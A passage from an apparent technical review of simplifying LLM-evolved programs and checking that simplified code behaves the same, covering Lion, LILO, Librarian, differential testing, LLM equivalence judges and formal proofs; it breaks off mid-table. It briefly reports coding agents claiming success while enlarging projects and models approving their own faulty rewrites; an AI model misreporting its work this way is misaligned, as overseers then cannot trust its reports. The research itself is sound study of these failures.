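One likely reason, suggested in the thesis, is that earlier requests for simpler code in the complete searches had already removed much of the code that could be cut. The programs in the single-step test had more left to remove because they came from runs that often had not used a simplifying prompt. The change of language model may also have contributed.

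The most successful of the ten prompts contained two programs and an instruction to keep only the most effective ideas from each. Merging two programs creates redundant code that can be simplified. In the single-step test with Gemini, this prompt produced code 19% longer than the average of its two parents, compared with 44% for plain combination. The prompts' success rates are not a controlled comparison, because some selection methods favoured certain prompts at certain stages. But this prompt also did better than plain combination in the later stage, when improvements were hardest to find.

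### Asking for a measured change

"Simplify" leaves the model to decide what to change. Van Stein, Kotthoff and colleagues (2026), in *LLaMEA-SAGE*, instead tell it which measured feature of the code to raise or lower. The system works in four steps:

1. It measures every program tested so far, including its tokens, parameters, cyclomatic complexity and the shape of its syntax tree.
2. It trains a statistical model to predict a program's score from these measurements.
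3. It finds the feature that contributes most to the prediction for the current program, and whether the contribution is positive or negative.
4. It adds a sentence to the prompt asking the language model to increase or decrease that feature.

The system could therefore ask for simpler code whenever simpler programs scored better. In the first experiment, on five functions with ten variables, it almost always asked for an increase, most often in cyclomatic complexity or the number of parameters. Van Stein and colleagues warn that this may be specific to the benchmark. The predictions also rest on correlations, which don't show that added complexity causes better scores. Because requests for a decrease were rare, the experiment gives little evidence about whether they would help.

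The language model, GPT-5 Mini, mostly made the requested change when the prompt also asked it to refine a program. When the prompt asked for a new algorithm, the extra sentence had no visible effect. In the plotted runs, new algorithms were almost always less complex than the programs before them, while refinement usually added complexity. Asking for a new algorithm may therefore limit growth in complexity even when the prompt doesn't mention simplicity.

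With the added sentence, the search improved faster at first but ended at about the same score as ordinary LLaMEA. In a second experiment on a wider set of functions, its average score after 50 programs was higher than ordinary LLaMEA's after 200. Neither advantage was statistically significant (p = 0.44 for both), but the experiments were too small to settle the question. Each comparison had only five pairs of runs, so even if the guided search had scored higher in all five, the two-sided test could not have given a p-value below 2/32, or about 0.06.

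More exact instructions may be easier to follow. Yin, Kononova and colleagues (2024), in *Controlling the Mutation in Large Language Models for the Efficient Evolution*, asked two OpenAI models to change a set share of a program, from 2% to 40%. GPT-3.5 Turbo changed a large share whatever the prompt requested. GPT-4o came much closer, especially when the prompt gave the share as a number of lines. Both models are now old, and the test measured the size of the edit, not the length of the program. Exact limits on length don't always work, as the overlong programs from LLM-Meta-SR showed.

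### Removing unused code without a prompt

A search can also simplify each new program automatically, without relying on the language model to follow a request. Mall, Phoo and colleagues (2025), in *DiSciPLE*, do this in a search for programs that predict quantities such as population density from satellite images. Each program returns a list of features, and linear regression gives each feature a weight and adds them up. Here is an invented example:

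```python
def features(image):
    homes = segment(image, "house")
    parks = segment(image, "park")
    rivers = segment(image, "river")
    return [homes.mean(), parks.mean()]
```

The simplifier first removes code that can't affect the result, here the line about rivers. It then drops any feature whose regression weight is less than about 5% of the largest. If houses have a weight of 0.8 and parks 0.01, it drops the park feature. The line that finds parks is now unused, so the simplifier removes it as well.

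The second step, unlike the first, can change the predictions, and it makes sense only if the features have similar scales. Measuring a distance in metres instead of kilometres makes its weight a thousand times smaller, although the feature is just as useful.

Mall and colleagues tested the search for population density with and without the simplifier, and simplification lowered the error by about 9%:

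| Version | Error near the training regions | Error in other regions |
|---|---|---|
| Without simplification | 0.2873 | 0.4184 |
| With simplification | 0.2607 | 0.3807 |

The opposite happened in genetic programming, where removing idle code made the search worse. Mall and colleagues suggest that irrelevant features interfere when the language model combines two programs. They used Llama 3 8B, a small model, and a stronger one might be less affected.

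The test doesn't separate the effect of removing unused lines from the effect of dropping weak features. Removing unused lines can't change a program's score, so it can help only by improving later prompts. Dropping weak features could also reduce overfitting directly. The comparison measured error but not length, so it doesn't show how much shorter the programs became.

### A standing instruction to an agent

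When an agent runs the search itself, people can put the preference for simple code in its general instructions. Autoresearch, a system by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, has an agent edit a language model's training script, run it and decide whether to keep the change. Fortune (2026) describes it as a single agent improving one piece of code along a single path. It keeps no archive of shorter alternatives, so any bloat the agent accepts carries over into later versions.

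The instructions tell the agent to weigh small gains against the complexity they add. *Karpathy's Autoresearch*, an online lesson about the system, explains that the instructions also reward deletions that maintain performance, to stop complexity from building up over 100 or more changes. The agent may therefore keep a simplification that only matches the old score, which LLaMEA's usual rule would reject.

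The instruction works like a complexity penalty without a fixed weight. The agent can therefore consider things that a line count misses, such as whether an added line is a clear special case or an obscure trick. But its standard may shift from one change to the next, and the same agent both writes the code and judges whether the complexity is worthwhile.

It is unclear how well agents follow the instruction. A short final script would not be enough evidence, because the agent might have written short code anyway. A better test would be to compare the length and performance of scripts from the same agent with and without the instruction, using several runs each. The logs could also show how often the agent turned down a small gain because of the code it required.

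## Simplifying a program after the search

After the search, people can simplify the winning program just once, without using model calls that could have raised the score.

### A procedure

Simplification starts with the winning program and a check that every change must pass, for example that the program's score stays within 0.1% of the original's. What counts as the same behaviour is a separate question, but the procedure works with any check a computer can run.

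1. Remove every statement that cannot affect the output.
2. Delete each remaining statement in turn and rescore the program.
3. Round each constant to fewer digits, and try a single value wherever two are close.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until a full pass changes nothing.
5. Ask a language model to improve the names, structure and comments.
6. Retune the remaining constants, allowing only round values.

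The simplification procedure should run the check after every change and undo the change if it fails. It should always compare the program with the original winner, so that small losses can't add up. A program with 20 statements and 10 constants needs about 30 evaluations per pass, compared with thousands in a typical search.

Step 3 could turn `0.4*a + 0.37*b` into `0.4*(a + b)`, if the check allows it. Without the limit on digits, the tuning in step 6 would soon bring back values like 0.3718. The tuning tool that Pelleriti and colleagues built for EvoTrace also moves the adjustable constants into one block at the top of the program, so a reader can see all the unexplained numbers together.

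The procedure can get stuck when two statements can only go together:

```python
def priority(item, bins):
    score = item - bins
    score = -score
    score = -score
    return score
```

This is the best-fit rule with two needless lines. Deleting either one alone reverses the ranking, so the rule picks the emptiest bin and the check fails, but deleting both changes nothing. Trying every pair would find this, but 20 statements make 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. A language model that reads the code will usually spot such a case, so it makes sense to return to step 2 after step 5.

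A deletion can also fail because other constants depend on the deleted line. Suppose one line adds 5 to a number and a later line compares the result with 12. If the first line is deleted, the threshold must change to 7. Retuning the constants before each check solves this, but if each retuning takes 24 evaluations, as in the EvoTrace tuning test, one pass over 20 statements takes 480.

### How Lion went from 21 lines to six

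The optimizer Lion is a well-known example of a cluttered search result that people reduced to a few lines. An optimizer is the rule that adjusts a neural network's weights during training. In *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023) evolved the standard optimizer AdamW with random edits, without a language model.

| Version | Assignments | Changes from the previous version |
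|---|---|---|
| Raw program | 21 | |
| Intermediate | 12 | Idle statements gone, constants shortened |
| Lion | 6 | Three functions dropped, three lines replaced by one, one constant turned into a setting |

Software went through the program line by line and recorded which earlier statements each variable depended on. A statement was idle, and could be deleted, if none of the program's outputs depended on it. Eight of the 21 assignments were idle, including one that subtracted a variable from itself and whose result was never used. Deleting them leaves 13 assignments. The intermediate version has 12 because it also multiplies by the learning rate once instead of twice, a change that deletion alone can't make.

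People did most of the remaining simplification. The intermediate program still stored a hyperbolic cosine in a variable called m. The software had kept this line because m was one of the outputs, although the next training step overwrites m before using it. Three other lines squared a number, took the square root and divided the original number by the result. Deleting any one of these lines would have broken the program, but a single sign function could replace all three because together they give 1 for any positive number and −1 for any negative one.

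These changes left the weight updates the same, but others did not. Chen and colleagues removed a function that capped the overall size of the gradient (the direction and steepness of the error) and an arcsine applied to the capped values, and saw no loss of quality. The arcsine barely changes small numbers. For example, arcsin(0.01) is about 0.0100002. The cap had more effect, because it stopped one unusually large gradient from dominating the running average of past gradients. Removing the arcsine first is safe, but removing the cap first could produce invalid values, because the arcsine is undefined for numbers above 1. A procedure that tried removing the cap first would have to try again after removing the arcsine.

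Rounding made the largest difference to the numbers. Write g for the current gradient and v for the running average. The raw program first computes a mixture

u = 0.1g + 0.9v

and then updates the average to

−0.1091g + 1.1091u = 0.0018g + 0.9982v

Chen and colleagues treated the two constants as about 0.9 and 1.1, whose product is 0.99, so Lion's average becomes 0.01g + 0.99v. Changing 1.109 to 1.1 alters the constant by less than 1%, but it gives each new gradient more than five times the weight and shortens the optimizer's memory from roughly 560 training steps to 100. This may well have been an improvement, since Chen and colleagues found that a shorter memory made training more stable and used 0.98 instead of 0.99 for language models. But a check on the constant alone, such as requiring it to stay within 1%, would have missed how much the behaviour changed.

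Lion now moves each weight by a fixed amount in the direction given by the sign of u, with a small pull towards zero. The simplification also saved memory, because m did not have to be kept from one step to the next. Lion stores only one extra number per weight, compared with AdamW's two. Training one image model took at least 16 chips with AdamW and 8 with Lion.

Chen and colleagues also tried simplifying the program further. Lion uses one mixture of old and new gradients to choose the direction of each step and another to update its memory, so they tested using a single mixture for both. On an image-recognition task, Lion reached 79.46% accuracy and AdamW 78.89%, while the two single-mixture versions did worse than AdamW, at 78.23% and 78.19%.

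They list the manual work as a limitation, but note that a search with insertions switched off could find some of the harmless deletions. Deletions also need careful validation at full scale, because a line that does nothing in a short run may prevent a failure in a long one. Their search used tasks that took about 20 minutes on one chip, while real training runs can be more than 10,000 times larger. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a review of optimizers, praises Lion as compact and readable but gives the same warning about optimizers found on small tasks.

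### Repeated rewriting by a language model

Today a language model could do much of what Chen and colleagues did by hand, including the renaming and restructuring. It is less obvious when to stop asking it for further changes. In *From Restructuring to Stabilization*, Peitek, Hess and Apel (2026) took 230 Java files from a public collection of textbook algorithms and asked GPT-5.1 to "refactor this code for improved readability". They repeated the request on each result for a total of five rounds, and the model had no memory of earlier rounds. They also ran the experiment on copies with meaningless names and comments, and on copies without comments. The table shows the share of lines that stayed the same in each round.

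| Starting version | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 45% | 76% | 86% | 89% | 92% |
| Meaningless names and comments | 31% | 65% | 80% | 87% | 90% |
| No comments | 44% | 71% | 82% | 87% | 89% |

The model did most of the rewriting in the first two rounds, even though the original files already followed good practice. It renamed variables, split code into smaller functions and removed nearly all inline comments. The number of functions per file rose from about three to six, and the code grew from about 58 lines to 73. A search that penalised length would have rejected many of these rewrites. Losing the comments could matter for an evolved program, because they may be the only record of what the code was meant to do.

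The files stopped changing much, but they did not reach a single ideal version. Peitek and colleagues measured how similar the changed lines were between versions. The originals and the copies without comments contained the same code, yet their similarity fell from 0.98 to 0.87 after five rounds. The similarity between the copies with meaningless names and those without comments rose slightly, from 0.85 to 0.87. Peitek and colleagues interpret this as convergence, but the first pair clearly moved apart. Gurkan and colleagues also found that repeated mutation by a language model tends to end in short cycles, often between two versions, so we can infer little about the quality of code from the fact that it has stopped changing.

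The wording of the request strongly affected what the model changed. When Peitek and colleagues asked specifically for better names, renaming still affected about 20% of lines in the later rounds, and the model sometimes went back to names it had already replaced. But the structure changed less, and the model added few new functions. When they asked for better comments, most of the changes came in the first round. For an evolved program, it would make sense to ask for better names once and then keep them.

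The rewrites introduced a few errors. For the 154 files with usable tests, the pass rate fell by less than 1% per round. The failures were typically in special cases such as empty input, which an evaluator can easily miss. The study did not test whether people found the new versions easier to read, so its main lesson for clean-up is that most of the changes come in the first one or two rounds.

A language model can also explain a program without changing it. *InferenceEvolve* (2026) evolves programs that estimate causal effects from data, which were longer than the baselines on all four benchmarks. Other language models then describe them in the style of a paper's methods section. Describing a program can't break it, but the description can be wrong, and running the program won't reveal the mistake.

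### Turning repeated code into helper functions

When the same code appears in several places, as the payoff table does in GPT-5.1's rock-paper-scissors program, moving it into a shared helper function can shorten the program and give the repeated idea a name.

Grand, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *LILO*, automated this for collections of small programs that edit text, answer questions about scenes or draw pictures. Their system looks for the helper that minimises

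length of the helper + total length of all programs rewritten to use it

One helper matched any vowel. Written out as "a or (e or (i or (o or u)))", the expression takes nine symbols, not counting brackets. If ten programs contain it, it takes 90 symbols in total. The helper reduces that to 19, with nine for the definition and one for each call. If only one program contains the expression, the helper raises the total from 9 to 10, so it isn't worth adding.

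The extraction tool gives helpers names like `fn_42`. Grand and colleagues therefore had a language model write a proper name and description for each, using examples of how programs call it. They then measured how many new tasks a language model could solve with each kind of library:

| Library | Text editing | Scenes | Drawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No helpers | 76% | 89% | 32% |
| Unnamed helpers | 53% | 86% | 21% |
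| Named and described helpers | 63% | 88% | 21% |

Unnamed helpers made the programs shorter but much harder for the model to use. Adding names and descriptions recovered part of the loss in text editing but none in drawing, where some descriptions were wrong. In one, a length that stayed constant was described as doubling. Helpers improved results in drawing when Grand and colleagues added a conventional search that systematically tries combinations of functions. With that search, the full system solved 49% of drawing tasks, compared with 38% without helpers. These figures are averages of three runs that varied widely. The language models are also old, but people are likely to have the same trouble with uninformative function names such as `fn_42`.

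*Refactoring Codebases through Library Design* (Kovačič, Lee and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to ordinary Python. Its system, Librarian, puts similar solutions to programming-contest problems into groups of three. A language model writes eight alternative versions of each group, using shared helper functions. Librarian keeps the version with the shortest description length among those that pass at least as many tests as the original.

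Here, description length means the total number of bits needed to encode the code using a language model's predictions. A token to which the model gives a probability of 1/2 takes one bit, and a token with a probability of 1/16 takes four. Twenty familiar tokens at one bit each therefore need 20 bits, while ten cryptic ones at four bits each need 40. Unlike a token count, description length can be lower for a longer program if its code is more conventional.

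Across ten collections of 30 programs, Librarian cut the description length by 47% and the number of tokens by 34%. The new versions passed 91% of tests, about six percentage points more than the originals. Programs called each helper about five times on average, but 38% of helpers were used only once. A single-use helper can still make code clearer by naming a step, but readers have to look elsewhere to see what it does.

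Kovačič and colleagues compared description length with token count and cyclomatic complexity as ways of choosing the best version. Choosing by description length also reduced the other two, but choosing by either of those did not reduce description length. In a small test, four people compared pairs of refactorings for 19 examples without knowing the scores. Description length matched their preferences best, and token count was a reasonable substitute. However, the judges were members of the research team, and they were told to give the most weight to whether other programs could reuse the helpers. The test provides little evidence about how quickly a newcomer would understand the code.

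Whole software projects were much harder to simplify. Kovačič and colleagues asked coding agents to combine related projects around a shared library. The description length grew in all 12 collections for which they list results, to between 1.2 and 9.1 times the original. Some agents wrote a library and imported it, then wrote the same functions again instead of calling them. These agents used models from early 2025, and current ones may do better. The results are still a good reason to measure the code before and after a clean-up, because an agent can report success even when it has made the project larger.

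### Simplifying afterwards or throughout

Simplifying only after the search lets programs keep statements that have no effect yet but may become useful later. In the search that produced Lion, about 70% of statements in the late programs had no effect. Chen and colleagues kept them on purpose. Each random edit changed only one statement, so if an improvement needed two new statements, the search had to add the first and keep it while it did nothing. Language models need this less because they can write both statements in a single edit.

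Simplifying a program after the search can reveal a simple rule under the clutter, as it did with Lion, but it can't make a complicated idea simple. In the invented packing example, cleaning up rule D might reduce it from 60 lines to 45 with the same 4.1% excess, but it would not turn D into the nine-line rule B, which packs items in a different way. If each of the many bonuses and penalties in the Hash Code program for self-driving cars adds a few points, a strict check will reject every deletion, and better names will only make the program a tidy list of special cases.

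Grand and colleagues have some direct evidence for simplifying throughout the search. They compared helpers that their system had extracted and refined during the search with helpers extracted only at the end of a similar search. They froze both libraries and gave a conventional search the same time to solve new tasks with each. It solved 64% of text-editing tasks and 41% of drawing tasks with the library built during the search, compared with 56% and 28% with the other. The helpers extracted during the original search had also influenced which programs that search found, so a cleaner final library is only part of the explanation. The test did not measure how readable the helpers were.

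The two approaches also work together. Chen and colleagues chose Lion from several discovered optimizers partly because it was simple, and then simplified it further. Someone with an archive of evolved programs could similarly simplify the best five or ten and then compare their sizes and scores. The highest-scoring program may barely shrink, while one with a slightly lower score may reduce to a few lines.

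## Checking that a simplified program behaves the same

Anyone who simplifies a program has to decide what "the same behaviour" means before checking for it. In *Functionally Equivalent or Not?*, Kachroo, Hui and colleagues (2026) define equivalence relative to a set of allowed inputs, a list of results to compare, assumptions about outside software and a time limit. A simplification can pass under one definition and fail under another. For a packing rule, people could compare the priorities it returns, the bins it chooses or its score on the evaluator's instances.

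### Three standards

Take an invented priority function for bins that hold 150 units and items of 20 to 100 units, all whole numbers:

```python
def priority(item, bins):
    if item > 150:                     # no item is larger than a bin
        return bins
    gap = bins - item                  # space the item would leave
    limit = 18 if item > 50 else 20
    return 500 - gap - 100 * (gap > 0) * (gap < limit)
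```

This is best fit with a penalty of 100 for leaving a small gap. "Small" means under 18 units for items larger than 50, and under 20 for the rest. Suppose the evaluator packs 20 instances. Three possible simplifications meet different standards:

| Change | Same priorities | Same choice of bins | Same score on the 20 instances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the `if` branch | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Drop the 500 | No | Yes | Yes |
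| Use a limit of 20 for every item | No | No | Possibly |

The branch never runs on allowed inputs, so deleting it leaves all their priorities unchanged. Deleting it would change the result for an item of 200 units, which is not an allowed input.

Dropping the 500 lowers all the priorities by the same amount, so their order and the choice of bins stay the same. The change would affect a procedure that opened a new bin whenever all the priorities were negative.

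Using a single limit matters only when an item larger than 50 would leave 18 or 19 units. Suppose items of 72 and 60 arrive. The 72 goes into an empty bin and leaves 78 units free. For the 60, the original rule gives that bin a priority of 482 and an empty bin 410, so the two items share a bin. The simplified rule lowers the 482 to 382 and opens a new bin. Whether this helps depends on what arrives next:

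| Items | Bins used by the original | Bins used with one limit |
|---|---|---|
| 72, 60, 90 | 2 | 2 |
| 72, 60, 90, 78 | 3 | 2 |
| 72, 60, 100, 100 | 3 | 4 |

Over many instances, such gains and losses can cancel out and leave the total score unchanged. The score can also stay the same because the case never comes up. If every item size in the 20 instances is a multiple of five, every gap is a multiple of five too, so no gap is 18 or 19.

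A simplified program for building a cap set only needs to reach the same score as the original, because anyone can check the new set directly. A simplified scheduler that keeps receiving new jobs should make the same decisions as the original, unless it is tested as thoroughly as a new one. Chen and colleagues did this kind of testing for Lion after simplification changed its behaviour. The decisions also need to match when the simplified program is used to explain why the original won, since it might reach the same score for a different reason.

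### Testing the old program against the new one

Rerunning the evaluator is the weakest check. It is quick, but it covers only instances that the search has already used, and the program may have overfitted to them. Held-out instances are better, though they can leave the same cases untested if they come from the same generator. In the example, new instances with sizes in multiples of five would again not reveal the changed limit.

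Comparing only scores also discards information, because packing 120 items involves 120 decisions but produces one score. A more revealing test lets the old program pack the items and checks, at each step, which bin the new program would choose given the same item and the same partly filled bins. If the two programs pack separately, one different choice changes the bins for all later items, so their later choices are no longer comparable.

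Differential testing compares the two programs on large numbers of random inputs. Nobody needs to know the right output, because any difference counts. Suppose the programs differ on a share p of inputs. The chance that n independent random inputs all miss the difference is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 0.05 gives the largest p that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

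If the original and simplified programs give the same output on 300 random inputs, they probably differ on less than 1% of inputs. With 3,000 random inputs, that limit falls to 0.1%.

The bound holds only for inputs like those in the test, and it requires those inputs to be independent. Decisions within one packing sequence are not independent, so a test with 100 sequences of 120 items has n = 100, not 12,000. If the two programs make the same decisions on all 100 sequences, the bound implies that they differ on fewer than about 3% of such sequences.

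The example has only 7,371 possible pairs of an item size and a bin with room for it. Using one limit changes the priority for 100 of them, or 1.4%. A test of 100 random pairs would miss the change about a quarter of the time, while a test of 1,000 would almost certainly find it. But a computer can check every pair in an instant, and that check is conclusive because this rule's score for each bin doesn't depend on the other bins. The FunSearch formula that subtracts the previous bin's score from each bin's score would need tests on whole lists of bins, and there are far too many lists to try them all.

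Rare differences are easier to find with deliberately chosen inputs. Kachroo and colleagues have a language model propose inputs close to each condition in the code, which here would mean gaps of 17, 18, 19 and 20. They tested 331 AI-written patches that had passed all of the projects' own tests. Running the code confirmed that 94 of them (28%) behaved differently from the official fix on at least one input. Some of these 94 patches may still solve the problem despite the difference.

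### How often language models change behaviour

In *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*, Dristi and Dwyer (2026) asked six language models to simplify Python programs or make them faster. The prompt told the models to return the original if they could not change it safely. The researchers compared each new version with the original on 1,000 or 2,000 generated inputs. Depending on the model, 19% to 35% of the new versions behaved differently. Programs rewritten for simplicity behaved differently about as often as those rewritten for speed.

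*Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (2026) compared 3,538 new versions and found that 933 behaved differently. Of those 933, 202 (22%) still passed the existing tests, which is about 6% of all the versions compared. The researchers had already removed another 830 that failed to run or took too long, and the paper warns against applying the results to every attempt.

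These models are old, and the best of them, GPT-4o, got 19%. The newer GPT-5.1 broke few programs in the rewriting experiment by Peitek and colleagues, but that experiment checked the programs with ordinary tests, which can miss many changes in behaviour.

*Articulate but Wrong* (Reddy, Lolla and Sanku, 2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on updating short functions from Python 2 to Python 3. Python 2 drops the remainder when it divides whole numbers and Python 3 does not, so 5/2 changes from 2 to 2.5. On functions affected by differences like this, 40% of the new versions behaved differently from the originals, compared with 7% on functions that needed no real change.

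The error rate depends on which outputs count as the same. In Python 2, 4/2 gives the whole number 2, while in Python 3 it gives the decimal number 2.0. Treating the two as equal lowers the error rate from 40% to about 27%. A packing rule would choose the same bin either way, but a program that uses the result as a position in a list would crash on 2.0.

Larger structural changes seem to carry more risk. In *From Cosmetic to Structural*, Hagatulah, Borg and Söderberg (2026) had an agent clean up 24,620 contest programs twice, once using only its own judgement and once with a tool that reports structural problems. The agent could not see the tests. With the tool, it made more structural changes, and more of its versions both passed the tests and scored higher than the originals on the tool's quality measure. But for programs that started in poor condition, the tool made this combined success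 less likely, mainly because more versions failed the tests. Evolved programs full of special cases may well belong to this group, so checking every change matters most for them.

### Asking a language model to compare two programs

A language model can also compare two programs without running them. In *EquiBench*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested 17 models on 2,400 pairs of programs, half of them labelled equivalent. The best model, OpenAI's o3-mini, matched the labels 78% of the time.

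Small edits are much easier to judge. In *SCRBench*, Saghatchian, Mahzoun and colleagues (2026) made one to five changes to short Python programs, such as renaming a variable or replacing a plus with a minus. Qwen3-235B judged 99.7% of the original and edited pairs correctly. In *Evaluating Language Models on Cross-Language Code Functional Equivalence*, Sun, Gheyi and Assunção (2026) used contest solutions written by different people, which are harder to compare. OpenAI's o4-mini made more mistakes on these, and its answers often changed when it was asked the same question again.

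An overall accuracy can hide a strong bias towards one answer:

| Study | Model | Programs | Correct on equivalent pairs | Correct on different pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | o3-mini | Graphics-chip code | 27.5% | 90.5% |
| Saghatchian and colleagues | GPT-4.1-nano | Short Python, small edits | 11.6% | 99.3% |
| Sun and colleagues | o4-mini | Python contest solutions | 80% | 93% |
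| Sun and colleagues | Mistral 7B | Python contest solutions | 100% | 2% |

When simplifying a program, wrongly approving a change is worse than wrongly rejecting one, because a wrong rejection loses only one possible improvement. Mistral 7B would approve almost everything. Models can also wrongly approve their own work. When Reddy and colleagues had each model review the versions it had written that changed behaviour on the trap functions, the models approved 83 of 262. One model approved all of its faulty versions, while several approved none.

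Some labels in the EquiBench benchmark are wrong. EquiBench treats two contest solutions as equivalent if the contest site accepted both, but Kachroo and colleagues found inputs that contradicted the labels of 216 out of 1,200 Python pairs. In one group of 400 pairs, 111 labels were wrong, so a perfect judge would have agreed with at most 72% of the group's labels, while o3-mini agreed with 84%.

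Gheyi, Melo and colleagues (2026) report in *Foundation Models as Oracles for Refactoring Correctness Detection* that GPT-5.4 recognised 93.8% of 226 faulty changes made by programming tools. Labelling every change faulty would have scored 100%, and only 41 of the changes altered behaviour, while the rest failed to compile. In one of the 41, a tool moved code into a helper function. The original program looked up the first entry of a list only if a certain condition held. The tool passed that entry to the helper as an argument, so the new program looked it up every time and crashed when the list was empty.

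A language model that makes mistakes can still flag changes that need a closer look. In *Detecting Behavioral Changes in Python Refactoring Implementations with Foundation Models*, Oliveira, Ribeiro and Gheyi (2026) used a small open model to review 217 changes made by Rope, a tool that restructures Python code. The model raised some false alarms, but the researchers used its output to find 13 distinct bugs, and Rope's developers accepted 12 of the bug reports.

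### Proving that two programs are equivalent

A proof covers every allowed input, including those nobody thought to test. But no algorithm can decide whether two programs behave the same for every pair of programs. For any program P, we can write a program A that runs P and then returns 0, and a program B that returns 0 immediately. A and B behave the same exactly when P eventually stops. An algorithm that could always decide equivalence could therefore decide whether any given program stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

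Short priority functions usually avoid this difficulty because they have no loops, or only loops with a known limit. A solver such as cvc5 can search for values that meet a list of conditions, or prove that no such values exist. For the packing rule, the conditions would be:

20 ≤ item ≤ 100, item ≤ free space ≤ 150, old priority ≠ new priority

When the only change is the deleted branch, no values meet these conditions, which proves that the two versions always return the same priorities. For the single limit, the solver finds a counterexample, such as an item of 60 and a bin with 78 units free. To show that dropping the 500 preserves every decision, the conditions should describe one item and two bins that the old and new rules rank differently. Some evolved rules contain logarithms or exponentials, which are much harder for solvers to handle.

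Some proofs are very short. *Refactoring and Equivalence in Rust* (2026) gives examples in which replacing two function names with their definitions makes both sides identical, which completes the proof.

Longer programs with loops need proofs in several steps, and language models can now write many of these. *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs* (Wang, Miltner and Chen, 2026) tested five models on 200 pairs of equivalent programs. The models had to divide each pair into matching pieces and state how the variables in the two programs relate before and after each piece. Software then checked whether each step was correct and whether the steps fitted together.

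Checking matters because a model can correctly judge two programs equivalent but explain it with a false claim. In one pair, both programs calculate a row of pixels in an image, but one resets two variables at the end of each pixel and the other resets them at the start of the next. When the researchers asked for an ordinary explanation, Claude Opus 5.5 correctly answered that the programs were equivalent, but it wrongly claimed that the two variables always match across the programs at the top of the pixel loop. At the start of the second pixel in one run, they were 0 and 0 in one program and 5 and 0 in the other. In its formal proof, the model described separate relations for the first pixel, the point between two pixels and the end of the row, and the checker accepted this.

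Across all five models, the checker accepted 56% of first attempts. Feedback about failed steps raised the acceptance rate to about 80%, and to over 97% for the two strongest models, GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. Many of Opus's early failures were formatting errors. When the researchers only asked whether the programs were equivalent, the models answered correctly 91% of the time, but all the pairs were equivalent, so always answering yes would have scored 100%.

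Each pair of programs had 25 to 86 statements in total, a realistic size for many evolved functions, but the researchers kept only pairs whose equivalence the solver could already confirm. Models could also leave steps unproved for the solver to check. The solver followed loops for only a limited number of repetitions, so proofs that rely on such steps are weaker than proofs that cover any number of repetitions. In the 146 cases where both GPT-6.1-Sol and GPT-6-Luna succeeded, Sol left about 7% of the statements to the solver and Luna about 77%.

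An unreliable author is less of a problem for proofs than for explanations because, as Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction*, the checker rejects any invalid proof. Kleppmann also expects AI to make formal verification much cheaper, so that people can verify far more software. They will still have to make sure that each proof covers the right inputs and uses the right definition of "the same behaviour".

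Simplifying a program may break an existing proof of the original, even when the behaviour stays the same. *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?* (2026) examines this for short programs and finds that changing a single name repairs many of the broken proofs.

### Randomness, rounding and running time

Removing a line whose result is never used can still change the results of a program that uses random numbers. If the line draws a random number, deleting it shifts every later draw by one place, so the two programs give different results from the same random seed even though their logic is the same. One solution is to give each part of the program its own random number generator. Another is to compare average scores over many seeds. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.02, the averages of 16 runs of each program will typically differ by about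 0.007 by chance, so this comparison can't reliably detect a smaller loss.

Rounding can also make mathematically equivalent programs give different answers. Kachroo and colleagues describe two programs that add up the decimal digits of a fraction. One uses exact long division, so for the first 16 decimal places of 10/3 it gets sixteen 3s, which add up to 48. The other uses floating-point division, which rounds the last digit to 5, so it gets 50.

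Allowing a small tolerance handles rounding differences in most numerical outputs, but not in decisions. If two bins have nearly equal priorities, a rounding difference can send an item to the other bin and change later placements. A reasonable check would accept a different choice only when the old program's priorities for the two bins were within the tolerance. Removing a constant that is added to every priority can also change the choice if the constant is huge. For example, if two bins have priorities −2 and −3, adding 10^17 to both makes them tie, because both sums round to 10^17 in double-precision arithmetic. Without the constant, the program prefers the first bin.

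Simplification can make a program slower, for instance by replacing a compact array operation with a loop that is easier to read. For a packing rule, the slowdown may not matter unless the program exceeds the evaluator's time limit. But many of the programs AlphaEvolve produces have a fixed time to search for better constructions. A simplified version that runs at half the speed tries half as many candidates and may find a worse construction. To check the logic, people should run both versions for the same number of steps with the same random numbers, and then measure their speed separately.

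## Whether people understand the resulting programs

A simplified program can pass every test of its behaviour and still be hard to understand. FunSearch's developers say that people can usually understand the programs it produces. Two computer scientists in France later analysed several evolved packing rules and found only one of them understandable.

### The claim and its grounds

Romera-Paredes and colleagues write that FunSearch's programs "tend to be interpretable", by which they mean "clearly easier to read and understand compared to a list of numbers". That is a low standard, but a reasonable one for cap sets, because earlier computer searches returned only the list of vectors.

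Their main example is the symmetry in the 12-coordinate program, which led them to their best bound. Another comes from cap sets with eight coordinates, where FunSearch found a set of 512 vectors, beating the previous record of 496. The priority the program gives a vector depends partly on whether the vector has the same value in mirrored positions, such as the first and the last. The researchers called this a reflection and used the idea to simplify the program by hand into an explicit description of the set. In slides for a 2024 talk, Romera-Paredes quotes the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg: "this idea of classifying by number of reflections is novel".

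These readers knew the problem well and had helped to design the search, so their success doesn't show how an outsider would do. Users can also do little to make the code clearer. In *Generative Modeling for Mathematical Discovery*, Ellenberg, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues (2025) present a version of FunSearch for working mathematicians, and note that users have very little control over the evolved function beyond the comments and description in the prompt. *Artifical intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024), a philosophical paper, lists the claim that the programs tend to be small as one of those that still "await assessment".

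FunSearch's bin-packing code is much easier to read than a neural network but much harder to read than a hand-made rule such as best fit. Those are the alternatives in bin packing, so the comparison with a list of numbers doesn't apply.

### A long rule with a simple strategy

Herrmann and Pallez (2025), in *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*, analysed two FunSearch rules that they call c12 and c14. FunSearch evolved c12 for bins of 150 units and items of 20 to 100 units. It is a threshold list much like the one that came second in the tests by Sim and colleagues:

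| Space the item would leave | Score |
|---|---|
| 0 to 2 units | 4 |
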